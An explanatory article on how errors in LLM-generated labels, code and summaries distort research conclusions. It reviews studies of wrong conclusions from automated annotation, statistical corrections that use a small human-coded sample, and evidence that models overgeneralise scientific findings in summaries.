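Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold. When the human labels fell just short of showing a significant difference, the LLM labels showed one almost 70% of the time. A researcher without human labels can't tell whether they would have given a borderline result, but wrong conclusions were also more common when the result from the LLM labels was borderline. Results far from the threshold were more reliable, though still often wrong.

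The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied widely by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and factual accuracy. Larger models did better, with diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk for the Llama models by about 14 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by another 5. More accurate labels usually meant fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task the risk was 50% even with labels that scored 0.93 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity.

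Following general advice about prompts made little difference. With accuracy and the other factors held constant, adding worked examples to a prompt lowered the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, and longer instructions didn't lower it. A better prompt can still help by making the labels more accurate, and the best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than 10 points on average. But a researcher needs human labels to tell which wording is best.

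The team also found no link between the risk and how well human coders agreed. They concluded that strong agreement between people doesn't make a task safe to automate. That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The team had removed texts on which the coders disagreed, so most of the tasks with measured agreement showed perfect agreement. Only five showed less, too few to reveal a link unless it is very strong.

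### How far to trust the 31%

Human coders make mistakes, so an LLM can disagree with them and be right. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that researchers can measure how often a model matches the human labels but not how often it is right. If people and a model are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the texts. A model that made no mistakes would agree with the human labels on only 90%.

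Errors in the human labels can also affect the conclusions, because random mistakes make real differences look smaller. A better labeller might therefore find an effect that the human labels had hidden, and the test would count it as a false positive. The quality of the coders matters for this reason. Cheng and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

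Removing the disputed texts made the remaining human labels more trustworthy. It couldn't help with the dozen or more tasks where each text had only one human label, since there was no disagreement to find. It also took out many of the hardest texts, on which the LLMs would probably have made more mistakes, so the real risk could be higher than 31% as well as lower.

To allow for sampling error in the choice of texts, the team estimated how likely each effect in the human labels was to be real, drew 1,000 sets of "true" answers from those probabilities and recalculated the risks. The risk of false positives rose, the risks of missed effects and reversed signs fell, and the overall risk hardly changed. This method does not account for systematic mistakes by the coders.

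A more serious objection is that a conclusion can change when the estimate barely does. At the 5% threshold, a result with a p-value of 0.049 is significant and one with 0.051 isn't, though the difference is trivial. The team therefore tested whether the two estimates for each hypothesis were statistically distinguishable. Where the LLM labels had led to a wrong conclusion, the estimates were distinguishable in 58 to 66% of cases, depending on the model. The rest could be small shifts across the threshold, or larger shifts in datasets too small to show them clearly.

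The best models' error rate would fall from 31% to roughly 20% if we counted only the cases where the LLM's estimate differed distinguishably from the human one. In the same check, the two estimates also differed distinguishably in 21 to 28% of the cases where the conclusion was right. The 31% leaves these cases out, but they are errors for a researcher who wants to know how large an effect is.

The choice of hypotheses may also have raised the risk. About half of them compared texts with and without a particular word, such as "Trump". That word is part of the text the model labels, so the model's mistakes could depend on it more than on a fact recorded elsewhere, such as the author's age. Researchers make comparisons like this, but perhaps less than half the time.

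The study also used older models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and the other 16 were open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Current models would probably produce fewer wrong conclusions, so the 31% is better read as a warning about the practice than as the error rate of a study that uses a model from late 2026.

### Equal scores, different estimates

Choosing a model with a high score does not necessarily avoid the problem. Besides their simulation of the antibiotic, Yang and Wang compared real models on MMLU-Pro, a standard test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models with similar scores gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that answered more than 60% correctly, the range was 16% to 38%.

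If two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Top models disagree less than that, so they probably share many mistakes, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. But they still make enough different mistakes to change a result.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published analyses with labels from eight LLMs, keeping the data and statistical methods the same. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. When trained graders scored the essays, the programme's estimated effect on pupils' writing about social studies was 0.44. With LLM scores, the estimate ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit, but a school deciding whether the programme was worth the money could reach quite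 different conclusions depending on which model scored the essays.

Random noise in the scores might explain why all eight estimates were too low, but not how the models ranked. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders', at 0.73, gave a lower estimate than Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with a correlation of 0.65.

The second analysis was about economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. The original study used crowd workers' labels and found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to connect Russian officials with good news than with bad. Labels from some of the LLMs reproduced this result. Labels from two of the eight gave the opposite result, that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news. One of the two was Gemma 3 27B, whose labels had given the estimate closest to the human one in the literacy trial.

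Whether a report credits officials for higher wages is partly a matter of interpretation, and Yang and Wang think the models understood the task differently. The crowd workers' interpretation may not have been the best one either. Disagreement between models over a category this vague is a reason to define it better before deciding which model is right. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting the coding rules over several rounds of discussion raised agreement between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on the scale used earlier, a much larger gain than general prompt advice gave in the 2025 test.

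They also found that no single model was best on all nine of their tasks from management research. Companies retire commercial models, which can make a published analysis impossible to repeat, so Cheng and colleagues suggest naming a backup in advance from the open models, which anyone can download and keep. For every task on which a commercial model did best, they found an open one whose performance was not detectably different. Naming a backup is a good precaution, but the literacy trial suggests that researchers should also run the final regression with the backup's labels, since two models can perform equally well and still give different estimates.

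### Texts that do not contain the answer

Newer models have fewer obvious weaknesses, but their greater background knowledge can also cause errors. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three commercial models from late 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures. Each text also appeared with control names, including an invented one. The models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied.

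Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous person, for example by describing a film star as a plumber. All three models labelled these according to the text every time. Other texts gave none of the details, only something like "recently joined a community choir", so the correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna often supplied the missing details from memory. It gave the public figure's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the famous name than when it used an invented one. The difference was 15 points for age and 7 for country. The other two models didn't do this.

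If a researcher used GPT-5.6 Luna to test whether newspapers state famous people's occupations more often than other people's, the labels would show a difference of about 17 percentage points even among articles that state no occupation. Checking the labels against people's real occupations would not reveal the mistake, because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the famous person. Human coders who recognise the name might make the same mistake, and the model would then agree with them perfectly.

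The wording of the prompt had a large effect here. Telling the model that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project raised the rate of remembered labels by 8.7 points, and offering a bonus for every specific label raised it by 12.4. Warning the model that the person might share a name with somebody famous eliminated remembered labels, as did replacing the name with a placeholder, though both changes made the gender labels worse. So a sentence aimed at a known error can work very well, even if general advice about prompts doesn't, but researchers have to know about the error first.

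Wang and Song deliberately left the answers out of the texts they wrote. Real articles about famous people usually say what those people do, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset. It would be largest in short texts such as social media posts.

### Code that runs without warnings

Researchers also use LLMs to write the code that prepares data for analysis. In a survey that follows the same people for years, the questions or answer codes may change several times, and researchers must combine the different versions into consistent variables. One mistake in the code can affect the records of thousands of people, much as one bad rule can mislabel thousands of proteins.

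In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models to create 102 variables, in 20 tasks, using data from Next Steps, a study of people in England born in 1989–90. They chose models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer because privacy rules often forbid sending such data to a commercial service. They compared the results, cell by cell, with those of code that experienced researchers had written and checked.

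The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 75% of the tasks. The weakest to produce usable output, Ministral 3 14B, completed 38%. Ministral's code ran without warnings and the variables looked normal, but it had coded some missing answers in the income data as 1 instead of −1. Surveys commonly use negative codes for missing answers, so the analysis presumably treated these people as having a real income.

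The team then ran simple regressions on the prepared data. The table shows the estimated differences in income at age 32, in pounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Researchers' code | Ministral 3 14B's code |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black African | 54 (−6 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19 and not | −39 (−64 to −12) | 11 (−15 to 36) |
| Male and female | 46 (25 to 67) | 38 (17 to 59) |

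The estimate for paid work changed sign, from −£38.64 to £10.60. The new interval includes zero, so a careful analyst would report no clear difference and miss a real one. The change in the ethnicity estimate is arguably worse, because a researcher might well publish the false result. The difference is uncertain with the correct data, but the faulty code makes it three times as large and highly significant.

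The regression output would not reveal the error, but a simple check might, such as counting the missing answers before and after the code runs. Three further regressions, on body mass index, gave almost the same results with either version because they didn't use the income variable. An analyst who checked only those would have thought the data were fine.

Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a single high-end graphics card, prepared data that gave exactly the right answer in all six regressions. However, it had failed a quarter of the tasks, and no model completed the housing tenure task. Nixon and colleagues recommend that a person review the code. They also cite a study that found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it assessed, so code written by people needs the same review.

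### Choosing a prompt for its result

Honest researchers can make all of these errors, but a dishonest one can also try different models and prompts until the labels support the desired conclusion, then report only that combination. In the 2025 test, at least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Part of this is due to the number of attempts, since 90 independent tries with a 5% false positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, the figure was about 70%. Trying many combinations is also cheap, since the team paid about $520 for all the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

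The usual defence is preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. But researchers using an existing model could secretly run the analysis before they publish the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a prompt and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this with 20 models and 11 set-ups on two tasks with no real effect to find: detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available, and detecting a fall in calories between two days of a person's food diary when nobody had tried to change their diet.

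When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diaries. Some of these differences between models are probably noise. The diary task used 100 pairs of days and counted a result as false if the model picked the second day as lower in calories in at least 53 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that in about 31% of attempts, so many of the false results would have disappeared on a second try with any model.

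The proposal also can't detect mistakes that successive models share. About a quarter of the false results appeared again with the next model, and a reader would have taken each repeat as confirmation.

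## Correcting automated labels with a small human-coded sample

A better prompt or a newer model can reduce labelling errors, but the researcher still doesn't know how much the remaining errors change the result. To estimate this, people can label a random sample of the same texts. The average difference between the model's labels and theirs in the sample is an estimate of the difference across the whole collection, so the researcher can subtract it from the model's average.

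Survey statisticians have long made adjustments of this kind, and two papers adapted them to machine learning. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for estimating averages, medians and regression coefficients. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who label documents and then use the labels in regressions.

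### Correcting a percentage

If every label is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, the corrected estimate is:

corrected share = model's share over all items + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. People then label 500 of the texts, chosen at random, without seeing the model's labels. In this sample, the model marks 155 texts as positive and people mark 120. They disagree on 65 texts, of which 50 are false positives and 15 are false negatives. The human rate is 7 percentage points lower than the model's, since (120 − 155) ÷ 500 = −0.07, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 texts is 23%.

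The 500 human labels alone would give 24%. The model marked 31% of the sample as positive but only 30% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many positive texts. The correction adjusts for this, which is why the two estimates differ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the margin of error from two sources of uncertainty:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the gap ÷ sample size + variance of the model's labels ÷ number of items)

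In the example, the gap has a variance of 0.125 and the model's labels have a variance of 0.21, which together give a margin of 3.2 points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.182, which gives a margin of 3.7 points. An analyst who used only the model's labels would have reported 30% with a margin of 0.9 points.

Reducing the margin from 3.7 to 3.2 points is a small gain. People could have matched it by labelling about 670 texts instead of 500, so the model's 10,000 labels saved them from labelling about 170 more. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap, which is still estimated from 500 texts. Running the model on a million texts would only reduce the margin to 3.1 points. A more accurate model would help much more. If it made 10 false positives and 5 false negatives in the sample, the margin would be 1.7 points, and people working alone would need to label about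 2,300 texts to match it.

For rare categories, this correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If 2% of texts are positive, the human labels have a variance of about 0.02. If the model is wrong on only 3% of texts, the difference between its labels and the human labels still has a variance of about 0.03, so the corrected estimate has a wider margin of error.

Later versions of the method avoid this by weighting the model's labels. In the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the researcher multiplies every model label by the same number, λ, in both parts of the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human labels. In the example the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 23.4% with a margin of 2.8 points, as precise as an estimate from about 900 human labels alone. *This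 human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that an estimate with the best weight is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. This isn't guaranteed in a small sample, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on six datasets with known answers by hiding most of the true labels. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the correction and 449 without it. In a study of gene activity, the correction reduced the number of labelled examples needed by about 15%, from 900 to 764. Treating the predictions as true gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer in all six datasets.

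### Comparisons and regressions

For a linear regression, the researcher first runs the regression on the model's labels for all the texts. A second regression, on the human-coded sample only, estimates how the difference between the labels (the model's minus the human's) varies with the same explanatory variables. Subtracting the second set of coefficients from the first gives the corrected result.

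This correction also works for differential error. In the earlier example, both groups had a true rate of 20%, but the model's labels gave 22% and 30%. People who labelled 250 texts from each group would find, on average, that the model was 2 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second. Subtracting these errors from the model's rates removes the false difference of 8 points. The corrected difference has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, compared with about 7 points from the human labels alone.

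An error-rate correction like Rogan and Gladen's gives a similar answer to the sample-based one for the single percentage above (22.7%), but it can give a badly wrong answer in a comparison. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined whether comments on news sites become more toxic deeper in a reply thread. In 1.25 million comments labelled by crowd workers, the toxic share fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. With labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose by 0.93 points. The model tended to wrongly label comments as toxic when they contained the word "you", and deeper replies address somebody more often. The textbook correction uses the same error rates at every depth, so it could only multiply the slope by a constant, and it increased the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points.

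Design-based supervised learning goes further than subtracting the model's errors. It first trains a second, simpler model on the human-coded sample to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. Each text then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

The second term applies only to texts that people labelled. If they label 500 of 10,000 texts, the probability of selection is 0.05. If the model predicts 0.9 for a text and people label it 0, the corrected value is 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or −17.1. This value isn't meaningful for that text alone, because the text also stands in for about 19 others that nobody checked. The researcher then runs the ordinary regression on the corrected values. Egami and colleagues divide the texts into groups and predict each group with a model trained only on the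 others, so that no text is predicted by a model trained on it.

Tests of the method used several social science datasets with 100 human labels each. On misinformation, the LLM was 78% accurate, but the 95% interval from its uncorrected labels contained the true share in only 0.6% of repeated trials. The corrected interval contained it in 96%. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the LLM was only 57% accurate, the corrected interval was equally reliable, but the typical error was barely lower than with human labels alone, at 4.9 points instead of 5.0.

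As described here, both methods correct labels used as the outcome of a regression. Labels used as an explanatory variable need a different procedure, because mistakes put texts in the wrong comparison group. For the remote-work study, Farahat recommends measuring errors among both marked and unmarked advertisements, separately for each group of similar ones. The people who check the advertisements should not see the salaries, because someone who expects remote jobs to pay well might let the salary influence the label.

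### Drawing the sample

The correction works only if the checked texts represent the rest. People often prefer to check the texts that the model marked, because most of the others are irrelevant. In the example, they would find that 50 of the 155 marked texts were marked wrongly and reduce the estimate from 30% to about 20%. That is too low, because it leaves out the 15 texts that the model missed.

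Egami and colleagues' method lets researchers give some texts a higher chance of being checked than others, as long as they know each text's probability of selection and none is zero. A researcher could check 10% of the marked texts and 2% of the unmarked ones, then give each checked text a weight of 10 if it was marked and 50 if it wasn't. Hand-picking suspicious texts doesn't work because each text's probability of selection is unknown.

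Unequal sampling is useful when a few texts largely determine the answer. Farahat points out that a random sample of 250 would contain about 18 missed remote jobs, spread over ten groups of advertisements, and that the precision of the corrected estimate depends on those few records. Yue found a similar problem when estimating how toxicity varies with thread length. Comments in short threads influence that estimate most, but a small random sample contains few of them. In the worst cases, 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 55% of the time with a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, and 79% with design-based supervised learning.

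Yue's alternative, Threadsafe, is more likely to select comments that strongly affect the result and are hard to predict. Its intervals had the intended coverage with 250 or more human labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were also a quarter narrower than those from design-based supervised learning. About a thousand labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity with reply depth.

Researchers also have to decide how many texts to check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning this number in advance. If researchers instead keep checking until the result looks significant, an ordinary test will give too many false positives, because each repeat of the test is another chance to get one. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes confidence intervals for an average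 that remain valid whenever checking stops. Its method also uses the LLM's labels to help choose which texts people check next.

### Modelling the errors

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2024) uses a likelihood-based method instead. The researcher writes one equation for how the true label depends on the explanatory variables, and another for how the model's label depends on the true label and those variables. Both labels are known for texts that people have checked. When a text is unchecked, the calculation adds the probabilities for its two possible true labels, as the earlier formula for apparent prevalence does for a whole collection.

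Software then finds the values that make all the observed labels most probable. In the two-group example, a marked text in the first group has an 82% chance of being truly positive (18 ÷ 22). A mark counts for less in the second group, where the chance is 60% (18 ÷ 30) because the model makes more false positives.

This approach can use the data efficiently, and it also works when the label is an explanatory variable. But it depends on the second equation being correct. If the researcher leaves the group out of that equation, the software applies the same error rates to both groups, and much of the false difference can remain. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning don't need a correct equation for the errors, so they are safer when nobody knows why the model makes them.

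### Testing 21 remedies

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the study of 2,361 hypotheses described earlier, also compared 21 ways of using human labels. People could label texts chosen at random, texts on which the LLM reported low confidence, or texts on which a second model predicted an error. The researchers could then analyse the human labels alone, mix them with the LLM's labels, or use them to correct for the LLM's errors. When they used the LLM's labels, they also compared ways of choosing the LLM.

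Mixing, which replaced the LLM's label wherever a human one existed, hardly helped. The false positive rate stayed at 30 to 38%, about the same as with no human labels. In the worked example, replacing 500 of the 10,000 labels would lower the estimate only from 30% to 29.65%, because the other 9,500 would keep their errors. Using the same 500 labels to measure the gap between LLM and human labels, then subtracting that gap from the full estimate, lowers it to 23%.

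With 100 human labels and no LLM, the false positive rate was around 10%. Design-based supervised learning also lowered the rate substantially. Another correction, confidence-driven inference, reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. People check the texts that the method predicts the LLM will mislabel, and the method adjusts the weight given to the LLM's labels.

But the corrections missed many more real effects, up to 60 percentage points more than mixing did. Baumann and colleagues call this "an inherent statistical trade-off". They found that 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used an LLM. But when there were very few human labels, adding labels from a strong LLM could reduce the overall risk. Choosing the LLM that best matched the human sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the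 risk by about 4 percentage points.

### The case for correcting

The 60-point increase makes the corrections look worse than they are. Tests on the mixed labels missed few effects partly because they too readily declared differences significant, including differences that did not exist. *Language Model Hacking*, a blog post about the study, argues that the margin of error from uncorrected labels is irrelevant because it ignores their systematic errors. A researcher with 100 human labels should check whether adding the LLM's labels improves on using those 100 alone.

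Even in that comparison, design-based supervised learning did slightly worse than human labels alone on both false positives and missed effects. The post calls this surprising and suggests that a few cases may have distorted the average. It also mentions a study by Eddie Yang and colleagues, which found that the method usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels to be useful. With fewer labels, the correction should still remove the bias, but the corrected estimate should be less precise.

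The design of the test may explain part of the result. No dataset had more than about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could cover up to 70% of a dataset. The correct answer was taken to be the result from all the human labels, so a sample containing most of them would tend to give a similar result. The corrections are meant for collections much larger than the sample, where the LLM's labels can add more information.

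Design-based supervised learning did better in a later test. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used three newer models on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, with human labels for 100 to 450 texts. The method beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Wang and Li mainly asked whether researchers should keep the probabilities behind the LLM's labels, since an ordinary label doesn't show whether the model gave it a 55% or a 98% chance. Using the probabilities in design-based supervised learning reduced the typical error in the regression coefficients by a further 0.6 to 4.1%. The total reduction compared with human labels alone was 8 to 21%, roughly what a researcher would get from collecting 20 to 60% more human labels.

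A simpler correction subtracts the LLM's errors without training a second model. Using the probabilities in this correction reduced the error by 3 to 21%. With ordinary labels, the correction did worse than human labels alone in all six combinations for comments and protests. It gave the LLM's labels full weight, as in the rare-category example. Without any correction, the probabilities were better than ordinary labels in only five of the nine combinations, so they can't replace human checking.

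In the same test, uncorrected labels from all three models gave coefficients closer to the right answer on the protest reports than corrected labels did. The uncorrected labels produced little bias, while the corrections added random variation from the human sample. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, similarly argue that labelling errors will rarely overturn a conclusion. But they warn that differential errors can make the error-rate correction they recommend fail, and they still consider a human-coded sample essential. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether a dataset resembles the protest reports or the news comments, where the LLM's labels reversed the trend.

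There is fairly strong evidence that correction produces valid tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports false positive rates close to the intended 5% for corrected tests, both in simulations and on four real datasets. On some datasets, the LLM's labels may not add enough precision to justify the extra complexity. A researcher can check by calculating the margin of error with and without them.

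### What a sample can't correct

All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If the coders consistently overlook sarcasm, the correction will move the estimate towards the same error. Even random mistakes by coders can matter. Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the label came from all of a comment's raters, but only 1.63 times as likely when it came from one. A study with one human label per comment would therefore correct its estimate towards the lower figure.

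The correction can't account for texts that a search or filter removed before sampling, because those texts could not be selected. Researchers can sample the discarded texts too, but a few hundred of them may well include no relevant items, as in the earlier screening example.

If researchers tune a prompt on the same 500 human-coded texts they use to correct its labels, the automated labels will match the human ones more closely on those texts than on the rest. The correction will then be too small, unless people label a second set of texts and measure the error on that. An unlocked test set causes the same problem in systematic reviews.

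A change of model can invalidate the correction too. Suppose researchers measure a gap of −7 points in January and the company updates the model in February. If the new version marks 25% of texts as positive when the true share is 23%, the old correction would give 18%. Labels can also change without a deliberate change of model. When Yue ran about 60,000 comments again in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's labels changed, though this moved the estimated trend by only 0.02 points per level. Researchers can guard against such changes by storing every label and drawing the human sample from the whole period, so that the measured gap reflects each version in proportion to its use.

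## Summaries of research papers: claims that grow broader

Unlike the labels in the last section, summaries can't be scored against fixed categories. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, avoided this problem by checking only how broadly each summary states the results.

Suppose a paper says, "In this trial, 62% of adults with mild insomnia slept longer after eight weeks of evening exercise." The table shows the three changes counted as overgeneralisation.

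| Change | Broader version |
|---|---|
| A quantified claim becomes unquantified | Evening exercise helps adults with mild insomnia sleep longer. |
| Past tense becomes present | After eight weeks of evening exercise, 62% of adults with mild insomnia sleep longer. |
| A description becomes a recommendation | Adults with mild insomnia should exercise in the evening. |

Linguists use the term "generic" for a claim about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it covers. For example, "children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. A summary that changes a finding from past to present tense presents what happened to the participants as a general fact about people like them. A summary that adds a recommendation gives advice that the researchers may have deliberately withheld because their evidence was too weak.

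### 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full articles on clinical studies. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and some of those models also produced 600 summaries of the full articles. Two researchers coded every text as broad or restricted. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

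Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o for a summary, 65 of its 100 summaries contained one, a net increase of 45 percentage points. The table shows the net increase for each model and prompt.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
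| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

In a sentence about prompts that ask for accuracy, the paper's abstract reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. But the 26% comes from the simple request, which did not ask for accuracy. When told to avoid inaccuracies, the three models overgeneralised in 60 to 73% of cases. These rates understate how often the models broadened a claim when they could, because 20 of the 100 abstracts they summarised were already broad. Llama 3.3 broadened 73 of the other 80.

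Across all the models, telling them to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. The researchers speculate that the effect resembles people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is because the people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers used most of the newer models through public websites with undisclosed settings.

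The researchers recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. This is reasonable advice for the models they tested, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 20 points, which fell just short of statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5 added 21, which just reached it.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service in which medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, so the paper's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is a little too broad. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would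 mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the share.

### What the count leaves out

One objection is that a summary has to leave something out. In one of the paper's examples, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind during a trial, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would accept that summary as fair, but it counts as an overgeneralisation.

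Changes like this strongly affect the headline figures. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes for the older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, since generics are in the present tense and recommendations normally are too. Many of these summaries also lost a quantifier, so the count reflects more than grammar. But it doesn't measure how many summaries were false, and the researchers did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

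The coding also misses some harmful omissions. "The drug was effective" would count as restricted because it is in the past tense, even if the summary left out the dose, the patients and the length of the trial.

Another objection is that scientists draw broad conclusions themselves. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. Given the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo added 30 broad conclusions to the medical set and 3 to the multidisciplinary set. The high rates therefore apply to medicine, where researchers usually report results in the past tense and summaries have more opportunities to broaden them.

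The human summaries are also a demanding comparison, because experts writing for doctors have good reason to be careful, while university press officers have more reason to exaggerate. According to research cited in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), about 30% of scientific findings become inflated in media coverage. A model could therefore be worse than *NEJM Journal Watch* and still be no worse than what most people read about science.

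These objections are good reasons not to quote 73% as an error rate, but they don't explain why the models differed, since all of them shortened the same abstracts. Claude 2's summaries added no broad conclusions overall.

### How readers understand a generic

Whether a generic misleads readers depends on how they interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each claim applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also produced 50 sets of ratings each.

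Generics seemed to apply more widely than past-tense claims, by about a third of a point. Compared with laypeople, biomedical researchers rated the scope of generics about half a point lower, and psychologists about a third of a point lower. ChatGPT-5 rated it a quarter of a point higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point higher.

So a scientist can write "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" and mean it narrowly, while the public reads it broadly. A summary that copied the sentence word for word would pass the 2025 test but still mislead readers.

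The researchers also asked people and chatbots how best to report a moderate, statistically significant effect from one study. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy to understand. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the humans'. ChatGPT-5's answers fit the earlier results, though a chatbot's survey answers are only indirect evidence about the summaries it writes.

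The human ratings are also limited. The published version of *Generics in science communication* notes that participants saw each claim without its context, and that a high rating may mean only that they noticed the claim's broad wording, not that they believed it.

### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 count with the leading models of late 2026. Belem and colleagues come closest, but they measured certainty (which rises when "may help" becomes "helps") rather than scope (which widens when "helped these patients" becomes "helps patients").

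Researchers asked models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings in the style of a newspaper, and to paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. Human judges agreed only weakly with one another, but the model's verdicts matched the human average more closely than a typical human judge's did. The table shows the results for three of the larger models.

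| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models made radiology sentences more certain much more often than they made them less certain. In the news task, GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Real news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, though journalists were not doing quite the same task.

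Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller or older models on 500 whole abstracts, and the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims. Increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers have not yet checked this longer version of the test against human judgements.

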